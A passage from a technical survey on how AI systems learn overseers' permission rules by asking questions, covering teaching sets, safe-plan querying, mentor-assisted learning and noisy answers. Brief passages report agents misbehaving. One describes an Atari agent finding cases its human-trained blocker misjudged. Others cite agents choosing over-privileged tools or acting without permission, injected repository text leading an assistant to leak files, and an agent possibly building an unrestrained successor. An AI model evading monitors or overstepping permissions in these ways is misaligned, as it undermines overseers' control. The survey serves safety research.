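They also have to know which class of rules the system has in mind. Suppose an overseer with four attributes forbids spending money and using personal data. They allow the price-list email, which goes outside the firm and cannot be undone. For the forbidden examples, they could use either of two pairs:

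| Forbidden examples | Secret lists left | Rules left if the system assumes only that added risk never makes an action allowed |
|---|---|---|
| An action that only spends money, and one that only uses personal data | 1 | 1 |
| The price-list email with a fee added, and the same email with personal data added | 1 | 50 |

Both pairs complete a teaching set for secret lists, and Goldman and Kearns's proof uses the pair based on the email. But if the system uses the wider class of 168 rules, the fee and the personal data may be a problem only when combined with the other risks. An overseer who doesn't know which class the system uses should choose forbidden actions with as few risks as possible.

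In other cases, the system needs to know something about the size of the rule. Goldman and Kearns give short teaching sets for rules made up of k forbidden combinations, but stress that the learner must know k. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the overseer has left a combination out.

Nearly all of the reduction in examples comes from assuming that the rule belongs to a particular class. Goschin proves that, for any rule in the class, the number of examples needed to teach it plus the number needed to prove that it belongs to the class is at least the total number of kinds of action. This is because the two sets of examples together identify the rule without any assumptions, which requires an example of every kind. A secret list that contains one of four attributes takes two examples to teach, so proving that the overseer's rule is a secret list at all takes examples of at least 14 of the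 16 kinds of action. With 40 attributes, the proof takes over a trillion examples.

Even a teacher who knows both the rule and the class may struggle to find the smallest teaching set. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the fewest examples that eliminate every wrong rule is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. As with the greedy strategy in Section 3, always choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules gives a result within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible.

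The theory assumes a teacher who always chooses perfectly, so it gives the fewest examples that could work. Real overseers may need many more. The pilot by Brown and colleagues does not show how many, because its participants compared drives that a program had selected.

An AI system can choose the examples itself if it has a guess at the rule. It computes a teaching set for the guess and asks the overseer to label each action in the set, using only ordinary membership queries. If the target is in the class and every label matches, the guess is right. If a label differs, that action is a counterexample. For example, if the guess is that "uses personal data" is the only one of 40 attributes on the list, the system can confirm it with two questions.

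## Asking only what the task at hand requires

An assistant with one job to do does not need the whole permission rule. It needs a way of doing the job that the overseer allows, or the knowledge that there is none. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, published by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in 2018, works this idea out for robots that might disturb things on the way to a goal. It describes the world by features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is shut, and the robot sorts them into three groups:

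- free features, which it may change
- locked features, which it must never change
- unknown features, about which the overseer has not told it

The robot treats unknown features as locked until a human says otherwise. This keeps it from changing anything without permission, but may leave it with no way to reach its goal. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same three researchers address this case by having the robot ask about one unknown feature at a time. It stops when it finds a safe plan, one that reaches the goal by changing only free features, or proves that none exists.

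For the office assistant, the four risk attributes can serve as features. An attribute is locked if it is on the overseer's list, so this is the class of secret lists from Section 1. Learning the whole list takes four questions. Suppose a client wants market figures, which the assistant would share through a link it can withdraw. The assistant can either buy a published set, with a right to a refund, or compile the figures from customer records. Both plans go outside the firm. The first also spends money, and the second uses personal data. Neither plan is irreversible, so the assistant has no reason to ask about "cannot be undone".

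The system also does not need to know the payment limit. If the published figures cost 120 pounds, it can ask whether it may pay 120 pounds, which takes one question, while finding the limit can take eight.

### Which features are relevant

A feature is relevant if the robot would change it under at least one possible set of answers. In the 2018 example, a robot must turn off a switch on the far side of an office. The quickest route dirties a carpet. If the carpet is locked, the robot can open a door and then either move one of two boxes or take a longer way round them. The carpet, the door and the two boxes are relevant. A third box and another door are not, because the robot's best plan would not change them whatever the overseer answered.

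To find the relevant features, the robot first plans as if it were free to change every unknown feature, and notes which ones the best plan changes. It then locks those features in different combinations and plans again, until it finds no new relevant features. Four relevant features have 16 combinations, but in this example the robot could skip 11 of them because it had already found the best plan for each. In the worst case, each additional relevant feature still doubles the number of planning problems.

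*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the principle more generally: a question has no information value if its answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation, or the value of any later action. Sometimes no question has information value. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a day's appointments and find a password-reset link. It found a plan that used no privileged tools, so it didn't need to ask the user for anything.

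Agents do not reliably look for plans that require less access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 language-model agents on 544 scenarios, in which six of them chose a tool with more privileges than necessary over 30% of the time. An agent that starts from an intrusive plan will ask for permissions that another plan would not need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing plans by the access they require, the effort they demand of the user, and their cost.

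### Finding a plan or proving there is none

Suppose the assistant has two plans that both go outside the firm. One also spends money, and the other also uses personal data. The assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that "goes outside the firm" is free, and a 60% chance each for "spends money" and "uses personal data". These probabilities come from the 2020 paper's example, in which two routes share one feature. It is better to ask first about going outside the firm, because a no rules out both plans. An obvious heuristic, picking the plan most likely to be safe and asking first about its most promising feature, would start with money or personal data instead.

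| What the overseer would say | Probability | Questions, outside first | Questions, money first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside locked, money free | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| Outside locked, money locked, data free | 0.12 | 1 | 3 |
| All three locked | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| Outside free, money free | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside free, money locked, data free | 0.12 | 3 | 3 |
| Outside free, money and data locked | 0.08 | 3 | 2 |
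| Average | | 1.7 | 2.24 |

Whatever order the questions are asked in, it takes at least 1.7 of them on average. Even someone who knew all the answers in advance would have to cite 1.5 of them on average to justify the conclusion.

With more plans, the best order is harder to work out. Zhang and colleagues find it easier to approximate when they treat the two outcomes as two set-cover problems. To prove that no safe plan exists, the assistant needs a locked feature in every plan. To prove that one exists, it needs a free feature in every blocking set, which is a minimal set of features that would rule out every plan if they were all locked. (The paper's term is "irreducible infeasible set".) The market figures have two blocking sets. One contains only "goes outside the firm", and the other contains "spends money" and "uses personal data".

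In an ordinary set-cover problem, one can simply choose the items that cover the most sets. Here a question makes progress on one problem if the answer is "free" and on the other if it is "locked", and the assistant can't choose the answer. The simpler of the paper's two methods gives each feature a score:

(chance it is free) × (share of remaining blocking sets that contain it) + (chance it is locked) × (share of remaining plans that contain it).

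"Goes outside the firm" scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the other two score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5 each, so the assistant asks about the shared feature first.

Using the simple score can lead to a poor choice of question when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the shared feature is free with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1 each, a safe plan exists only 17% of the time, so the quickest way to settle whether one exists is usually to show that both of the other features are locked. Under the simple score, the first question is still about the shared feature, and the average is 2.71 questions. A second score estimates how many questions would remain after each answer, weighted by the chance that a safe plan exists. Under this score, the first question is about one of the other features, and the average falls to 2.09.

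Zhang and colleagues list the blocking sets by looking for sets that share exactly one feature with every plan, but this misses some. Suppose three plans need features a and b, b and c, and a and c. Any two features form a blocking set, but each pair shares both of its features with one of the plans. The formula therefore finds no blocking sets, and the method would report that a safe plan exists before asking any questions. Its last step, which computes the plan, would then fail, so the robot would not do anything forbidden. Using the definition of a blocking set directly corrects the error.

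The 2020 paper leaves a performance guarantee for its scores to future work, but a closely related guarantee already existed in the theory of sequential testing. That theory studies how to find the value of a logical formula by testing its variables one at a time, for instance in medical diagnosis. Here the formula is "all the features of the first plan are free, or all those of the second are, and so on". Allen, Hellerstein and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of DNF Formulas*, prove that finding the best order is NP-hard even if every plan has only two features and all questions take the same effort. They also report a method by Deshpande and colleagues for cases where the plans and the blocking sets are both listed. With k plans and d blocking sets, the average effort it requires is within a factor proportional to log(kd) of the lowest possible. The lists can be long, though. Ten plans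 that each need two features of their own have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 blocking sets.

### How many questions it took in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested their scores on a 6-by-6 grid with five walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, all placed at random. A robot had to cross the grid to a switch without dirtying a locked carpet. For each carpet, they chose the probability that it was free at random between 0 and 1. They ran 200 trials for each setting.

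The plotted averages range from roughly 1.5 to 3 questions, while learning the status of every carpet would take 10 to 14. Some of the difference may come from the layouts, since a robot with a carpet-free route doesn't need to ask anything. Both scores came close to the optimal strategy and beat the simpler heuristics. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question, compared with at most about 12 seconds for the other methods. Each relevant carpet can be free, locked or unknown, so with 14 of them the optimal method may have to consider 3¹⁴, or nearly 4.8 million, states of knowledge.

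The researchers then kept the number of carpets at 14 and varied how likely they were to be free. Simple heuristics did well only in particular ranges. Looking only for a safe plan worked when most carpets were probably free, and looking only for a proof that no safe plan existed worked when most were probably locked. The two scores stayed close to optimal throughout.

On a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, listing every plan and blocking set would have taken too long, so the program stopped after five seconds and used what it had found. Computing the optimal strategy was also infeasible, so the methods were compared with an oracle that knew every answer and asked only the questions needed to prove the outcome. The average number of questions ranged from about one to nine, depending on the method and the probabilities, and the second score came closest to the oracle. These results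 all come from simulations with perfect answers, but they suggest that the number of questions depends much more on the routes to the goal than on the number of unknown features.

### Improving on a plan that is already safe

In the 2018 paper, the robot starts with a safe plan that may be slow. It can ask the overseer one query about up to k features, and the overseer says whether each is free. The robot has no probabilities to work with, so it chooses its query by minimax regret. For each possible query, it calculates how much worse off it could be, in the worst case, than if it had asked the best other query of the same size. It then asks the query with the smallest worst-case loss.

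Suppose the office assistant has a safe plan that takes 60 minutes. A plan that spends money would take 20 minutes, and one that uses personal data would take 10. The assistant may ask about only one of these two permissions. If it asks about money, the worst case is that only using personal data is permitted. It then takes 60 minutes to do a job that the other question would have reduced to 10, a regret of 50 minutes. If it asks about personal data, the worst case is that only spending money is permitted, and the regret is 60 − 20 = 40 minutes. It therefore asks about personal data, because that question has the smaller worst-case regret.

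Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets, leaving the left column and top row clear so that a safe route always existed. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find a minimax-regret query, and it found one much faster than checking every combination did. Its advantage over a greedy heuristic and random queries was largest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all the relevant features, almost any query worked. Once the 2020 method has found a safe plan, the robot can use this algorithm to look for a better one with any remaining questions.

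### Where the assumptions matter

Both papers assume that every answer is correct and final. If the human mistakenly answers "locked" about going outside the firm, the assistant gives up on the market figures. A mistaken "free" can lead it to take a forbidden action.

The independence assumption has two parts. The first is that one answer reveals nothing about another feature. If this is wrong, the assistant usually just asks more questions than it needs to. As Zhang and colleagues point out, if all the boxes have the same status, the robot needs to ask about only one. Poor probability estimates are also fairly harmless, because the robot never acts on them. An assistant that used the pessimistic estimates above (0.9, 0.1 and 0.1) when the true figures were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 would average 2.24 questions instead of 1.7, and its plan would be just as safe.

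The second part, that the overseer judges each feature separately, affects safety. If the overseer forbids personal data only when it goes outside the firm, truthful answers can mislead the assistant, as in Section 1, into sending figures compiled from customer records to the client. The 2018 paper allows for restrictions on combinations of features, and for "revertible" features such as a door that the robot may open but must close again. The robot then has to plan for every relevant combination of values, and there can be very many.

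With only a few plans, the assistant can avoid the problem by asking about each plan as a whole. If the chances are independent, the overseer allows the first plan with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The assistant then needs 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 questions on average, the same as with the best order for features, and never more than two. This works less well for long tasks, because ten steps with two options each give 1,024 plans but only 20 options to ask about.

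The list of features must also be complete. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot that pushes a box over a rug because its model leaves out the harm to the rug. The robot doesn't know to ask about the rug, so the paper proposes that it learn from user feedback or that people alter the surroundings. A proof that no safe plan exists also depends on the model being complete, and a new tool or supplier can make the proof obsolete.

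### Weighing the answer against the interruption

Recent work on language-model agents still limits questions to what is relevant to the task, but usually drops the rule that anything unknown is forbidden. It builds on value of information, the amount by which an answer is expected to improve the agent's next decision. In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) found that choosing questions for their expected gain tended to work better than choosing them to reduce uncertainty.

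In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent asks a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In *MINT* (Fang, Imani and Lan, 2026), an agent asks about an unfamiliar object only if its unknown properties would noticeably affect the plan. In simulated tasks, one to three yes/no questions per object brought the agent's results close to an expert's.

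*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar rule on cooking tasks with simulated users who have hidden preferences. Without examples of other users' preferences, the agent satisfied about half of the preferences, nearly as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56–59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it often chose to act first and let users correct it afterwards.

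That is reasonable when an agent is drafting an answer, but not when it might wipe a drive. An expected-value rule can lead an agent to act without permission. Suppose an action is worth 10 if the overseer allows it and −100 if they forbid it, and the agent estimates a 1% chance that it is forbidden. Acting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 on average. If asking first subtracts 2, it is worth 0.99 × 10 − 2 = 7.9, so the agent doesn't ask. The rule of Zhang and colleagues would require it to ask. A designer could combine the two rules by requiring permission for every unknown feature and using value of information only to choose between questions about how to do the job well.

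### When the next task arrives

If the overseer locks "goes outside the firm", the assistant drops the market figures after one question, with eight of the 16 secret lists still possible. Its next job might be to clear out old drafts, which depends on "cannot be undone". It has learned nothing about that attribute, so it has to ask again, perhaps when the overseer is busy. But as long as answers carry over, the assistant never asks about the same attribute twice, so the total for secret lists never exceeds one question per attribute, however many tasks arrive.

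Carrying permissions over can leave an assistant with more access than its current task needs. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools for that repository, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Malicious text in a public repository could then cause it to publish private files. A narrower token would prevent this, but the next task, fixing a failed build, requires permission to write code. Parkinson and colleagues propose that extra permissions should expire automatically, and that the owner should consider making one permanent only if the assistant keeps needing it. They have not yet tested the scheme, which may require the assistant to request the same permission more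 than once.

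## Asking while the system is already acting

In the earlier sections, the system could ask first and act afterwards. An assistant in daily use has to handle cases in the order they arrive, and a single wrong action, such as wiping the shared drive, may be impossible to repair. Most learning algorithms try every option and make up for early mistakes later, which does not work if a mistake is permanent.

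### Watching every action

The most cautious arrangement is for a human to check everything the system does. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with programs learning to play three Atari games. They defined a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For four and a half hours, a human watched every frame of the slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic move with a safe one. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate these decisions, and this "blocker" supervised the rest of the training at full speed.

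In Pong and Space Invaders, the learning program never caused a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the blocker only reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The program could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, so in effect it was searching for situations that the blocker would misjudge. With an early version of the blocker, it found one after about 16 million frames, when it waited for its pursuer in the top right-hand corner of the screen. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

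Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, at one per 166 observations and 0.8 seconds per observation, took a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to keep away from the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where some of the dangerous ledges are hard to reach, the projected time is at least a year.

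A well-behaved system therefore takes a lot of human time to supervise in this way. If the office assistant proposes a forbidden action once in 1,000 times, the overseer has to judge 120,000 actions to see 120 forbidden ones, which takes 333 hours at ten seconds each. One remedy Saunders and colleagues suggest is to call the human only when the system approaches an unfamiliar situation. They add that the method for deciding when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

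### A mentor who can be asked at any step

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when selective asking can be safe. At each step, the system sees a case and either acts or asks the overseer, called a mentor, who shows it what they would do. If the only two actions are "go ahead" and "hold off", asking is a membership query, but the system can ask only about the case in front of it.

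The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Even a one-in-a-million risk per step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through a million steps. The system's regret, or added risk, is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the system's. The system never observes payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

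It also needs a reason to apply an answer to other cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that what is safe in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in case x, and let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a in that case. For some constant L, and for any two cases x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Suppose payments of 0 to 1,000 pounds are mapped to a scale from 0 to 1, and L is 1. Treating a payment of 390 pounds as the mentor treated one of 380 then adds at most one percentage point of risk. The assumption fails if the description leaves out something important. For example, if it omits whether the price list goes to a client or a competitor (Section 2), the distance between the two emails is zero even though only one of them may be safe.

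### Why some mentors are impossible to learn from

Even with this assumption, the system cannot always stop relying on the mentor. Suppose the number of questions is sublinear in T, meaning that the share of steps with a question falls to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected regret then approaches 1. This means that for any method that asks so rarely, some mentors never cause a catastrophe, but a system learning from them almost certainly does. The result holds even if the cases are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the system knows L and every case in advance.

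The proof divides the range of cases into f equal sections. In each section, one of the two actions is safe throughout, and the safe action can differ from section to section in any pattern. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and becomes riskier towards the middle, where the risk reaches L/(2f). Because both actions are safe at the edges, an answer about one section gives the system no information about the next, so it has to guess in every section it has not asked about.

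For example, with a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections contain no question. If a coin toss decides which action is safe in each of these, the system is wrong on about 450,000 steps, each with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would be so mild that even a system that always guessed wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving.

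### Asking at random and asking about unfamiliar cases

The mentors in this proof can switch between actions any number of times. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a finite set of policies that approximates every policy the mentor might have, and give each one the same weight.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a fixed probability. After an answer, reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
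3. If there was no random question, pick a policy at random, with chances in proportion to the weights.
4. Look for the closest recorded case in which the mentor took the action that this policy recommends. If it is further away than a set distance, ask the mentor and record the answer.
5. Otherwise, take the recommended action.

Policies that often disagree with the mentor lose weight and so have less influence, which limits the number of mistakes. The distance check limits how bad each mistake can be, because the mentor has taken the same action in a similar case.

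The guarantee holds for cases arriving in any order if the class of policies has a finite Littlestone dimension (Section 4). It also holds if the class has a finite VC dimension (Section 5), provided no small range of cases turns up far more often than it would if all cases were equally likely. The system has to know the class and the number of steps, but not L.

If n dimensions describe a case, the number of questions is at most of order

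T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

and the added risk is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)). The figures below leave out constants and logarithms, so they only indicate the scale.

Payments that differ only in their amount have one dimension (n = 1). For a million steps, the formulas give about 100,000 questions, or 278 hours at ten seconds each. Nearly all of these are the random questions, which the system asks on one step in ten. It also asks whenever the closest matching payment differs by more than 10 pence. With ten dimensions, the total is about 720,000 questions, or 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

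At a million steps, the added risk is about 0.01 for one dimension and 0.5 for ten, ignoring the logarithm. Including the logarithm multiplies both by about 14, so the bound for ten dimensions exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

For a single dimension, Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler method with explicit constants. The system divides the scale into g equal intervals, asks once in each interval where a case turns up, and reuses the answer there. After using an interval for T/g steps, the system splits it in half and asks again. If the mentor's policy divides the scale into at most K stretches with one action each, the added risk is at most 2LKT/g². A payment limit has K = 2. With L = 1 and g = 10,000, the system asks at most 50,000 questions in a million steps, and the added risk is at most 4%.

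A system that knows it is looking for a single payment limit can ask far fewer questions when amounts arrive in random order. It needs to ask only when a payment is larger than every approved one and smaller than every refused one. Over a million payments, that happens fewer than 30 times on average, and the system never makes a wrong payment. If the payments rise a penny at a time, it has to ask about each one until the first refusal.

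### The exception that similarity rules out

The saving disappears if the overseer might forbid one narrow range of amounts somewhere on the scale. Plaut and colleagues prove that without the similarity assumption, any method that asks a sublinear number of questions has worst-case regret that approaches 1, even when the cases are random. This is the problem of the single forbidden action from Section 3, except that taking the forbidden action can now be catastrophic.

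Suppose the system asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, and the forbidden range is one of 32,000 sections. The chance that at least one question falls in that range is about 3%, but around 31 of the million steps fall inside it.

The similarity assumption removes the problem by limiting how dangerous such a range can be. If L is 1, wrongly making a payment in a forbidden range one pound wide adds at most 0.05 percentage points of risk, because an allowed payment is never more than 50 pence away. The assumption gives no such protection when an assistant must never email one particular client out of 200, unless the assistant's description of the cases places that client far from the others.

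### What "sublinear" promises

A sublinear number of questions can still be very large, and it keeps growing. In the one-dimensional case, the share of steps with a question is 10% at a million steps and doesn't fall to 1% until a trillion. With ten dimensions, halving the share takes over four trillion times as many steps.

The questions do not necessarily become rarer during a run, because the system sets the probability of a random question at the start, based on the planned number of steps, and keeps it fixed. The bound on total added risk is smaller for longer planned runs, but within any one run the risk only accumulates.

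The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a system that closely follows a careless mentor can have almost no regret and still cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no available mentor is nearly always safe.

### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the system and the mentor on the same sequence of cases. In practice, an action can change every later case. If the assistant wipes the shared drive, for example, it has to do all its later work without those files. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the system. There, the system has to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, and the paper compares it with a mentor who starts from the same situation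 and makes their own choices from there.

The proof has three parts. The first turns a method that is given the right answer at every step into one that learns from occasional random questions. The second adds the rule about asking in unfamiliar cases. The third shows that avoiding catastrophe is enough to earn nearly as much as the mentor. Each step is worth at most 1, and a departure from the mentor's behaviour can at worst lose the value of all the remaining steps. So if the added risk is at most r, the system earns at most (T + 1) × r less than the mentor.

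The new version needs fewer questions, of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with a slightly looser bound on the added risk. The saving comes from making full use of the fact that one policy in the class, the mentor's own, agrees with every answer. If the system asks at random on a share p of the steps, the bound on its mistakes now grows with 1/p instead of 1/p². For a million steps, again without constants and logarithms:

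| Dimensions | Questions, 2024 | Added risk, 2024 | Questions, 2025 | Added risk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

The shortfall in reward is of the same order as the number of questions, so with ten dimensions the system could lose more than half of what the mentor would earn.

The 2025 paper describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use. Building the finite set of policies takes a lot of computation, and the system needs a perfect measure of how similar two cases are. Reliable detection of unfamiliar cases is still an open problem. According to the paper, a set of examples collected beforehand should greatly reduce the number of questions, because the system would no longer have to cover every region by asking.

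The theorems also assume that the system asks whenever its rule requires it. Language models do this less reliably. In a control test with 20 cases, Pochampally gave models from five families a standing policy and a task, and let them either act or ask. The models chose correctly about 90% of the time when they had permission, but only 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the scoring, when they didn't.

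An assistant working overnight may have nobody to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a system that can choose to do nothing, which is always safe, but then it learns nothing. Acting can bring only a limited gain, while the loss can be arbitrarily large. Liaw and Plaut prove that if a system always acts on its first case, however unfamiliar, its expected loss can be infinite. But if every case is unlike anything familiar, the system has no safe way to learn where acting would help. Their cautious algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. When cases come from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average loss per step, compared with the best choices, tends to zero.

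### Agents that assume the worst

An older approach doesn't use the similarity assumption. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has a list of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

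To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to its beliefs. It hands control to the mentor if the mentor's plan looks better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking tends to zero. They give no finite bound on the number of questions, so their results would still hold for an agent that asked at each of its first billion steps and never again.

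Their safety result covers events that nobody has thought to describe. For any event that a program could recognise within set limits on time and memory, the list includes a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. While the agent considers this model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the model's initial probability. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound below 1% requires β above 0.99999999.

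Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain an actual rate with a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, trying a new scheme could therefore improve its rewards only slightly but risks a large loss. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below, and also at random times, so that it can learn from the mentor's actions.

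Random handovers to the mentor take up on the order of T^(2/3) × log T of the first T steps, regardless of the number of dimensions. Under the handover schedule with a discount factor of 0.9, they take up at most about 308,000 of the first million steps. At that discount factor, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The expected number of handovers for safety has a fixed limit proportional to L. To guarantee that the agent is never the first to cause an event whose shortest description takes K bits, L must be at least of order 2^K. For a 20-bit description, L is about a million. If the true model of the world starts with a probability of one in a million, the limit is about 145 million handovers. The agent also avoids harmless novelties, and it might build a successor without the same restraint.

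Neither agent is practical, and Ebtekar and Cohen's is not computable. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines what happens when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one. If the learned predictor's error is at most b, raising the agent's threshold by (L + 1) × b ensures that it still defers whenever the ideal agent would. With a threshold of −1 and L = 1,000, an error bound of 0.002 raises the threshold above 1, the highest possible value, so the agent would defer to the mentor at every step.

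## What random errors do to the counts

The counts so far are for the case where every answer matches the target. Now suppose each answer is wrong with probability p, regardless of the question and the other answers. Slips of the finger and misread screens fit this description fairly well.

When answers contain random errors, deleting every rule that disagrees with an answer is risky, because one wrong answer deletes the correct rule and no later answer can restore it. For example, if possible payment limits are multiples of 10 pounds and the correct limit is 380, the overseer might approve 500 pounds by mistake at the first question. The system then deletes every limit below 500. The overseer correctly refuses all the larger payments the system asks about, so the system settles on a limit of 500 pounds. It can't detect the mistake from the answers, because they all fit that limit.

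The more questions a search takes, the more likely it is to go wrong. If the limit can be any amount from 0 to 10,485.75 pounds, to the penny, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible rules and bisection takes 20 questions. At an error rate of 0.2, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is 1.2%. Asking each question several times can bring the chance of failure, δ, down to 0.05. So can keeping the rules that an answer contradicts but giving them less weight.

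### Asking the same question again

The system can ask each of the 20 questions several times and accept the majority answer. If it asks each question 17 times, the chance that at least one of the 20 majority answers is wrong is 5.04%, slightly above the target. If it asks each question 19 times, each majority answer has about a 0.16% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong falls to 3.1%. This method therefore takes 380 questions, or a little over an hour at ten seconds each.

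Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives a general formula for a search that would take n₀ questions without errors. It is enough to repeat each question

ln(n₀/δ) / (1/2 − p)²

times. In this example that comes to 67 repeats, far more than the exact calculation requires, but the formula shows how the cost grows as answers approach coin tosses. Halving the gap between p and one half quadruples the number of repeats.

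Repeating each question a fixed number of times wastes queries when the first few answers agree. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a method that stops repeating a question as soon as one answer leads by a set margin. Here a lead of five is enough, because the leading answer is then wrong only 1 time in 1,025. Each question takes about 8.3 answers on average, which brings the total down to 167.

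### Reweighting rules instead of deleting them

Repetition settles each question before moving on to the next. The second method never settles any question for good:

1. Give every rule the same weight.
2. Ask about the action for which the rules that allow it and the rules that forbid it have the most nearly equal total weight.
3. Multiply the weight of each rule that agrees with the answer by 1 − p, and the weight of every other rule by p.
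4. Repeat until one rule has at least a share 1 − δ of the total weight.

With the limit of 380 pounds and p = 0.2, the mistaken approval of 500 pounds multiplies the weight of the limits below 500 by 0.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The system next asks about 690 pounds and then 570, and the overseer truthfully refuses both. Those two refusals move the point that divides the weight evenly back to 490 pounds, so the fourth question is already below 500, where the true limit is.

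The benchmark for this method is

log₂|C| / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A yes-or-no answer can carry one bit of information if it is always right, but at most 1 − H(p) bits if it has error rate p. H(p) is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain it is whether an answer is right. It is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is one half. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) explains the link to communication theory. The overseer is like someone sending a message, here 20 bits long, over a line that sometimes flips a bit. The system is the receiver, and its choice of next question tells the overseer what arrived.

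At p = 0.2, H(p) is about 0.72, so each answer carries at most 0.28 bits and the benchmark is 72 questions. The table compares the methods for 2²⁰ payment limits and δ = 0.05. The fourth column gives a proven upper bound on the average number of questions for a version of reweighting.

| Error rate | Fixed repeats and majority | Repeats until one answer leads, on average | Reweighting, on average at most | Benchmark | Benchmark ÷ 20 |
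|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 100 | 68 | 42 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 75 | 52 | 38 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 380 | 167 | 95 | 72 | 3.6 |

The multiplier in the last column rises steeply after that. At an error rate of 0.4 it is about 34.

### What the theorems require

The reweighting column comes from a 1974 theorem by Burnashev and Zigangirov. As Gu and Xu report it, the average number of questions for N rules is at most

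(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p)).

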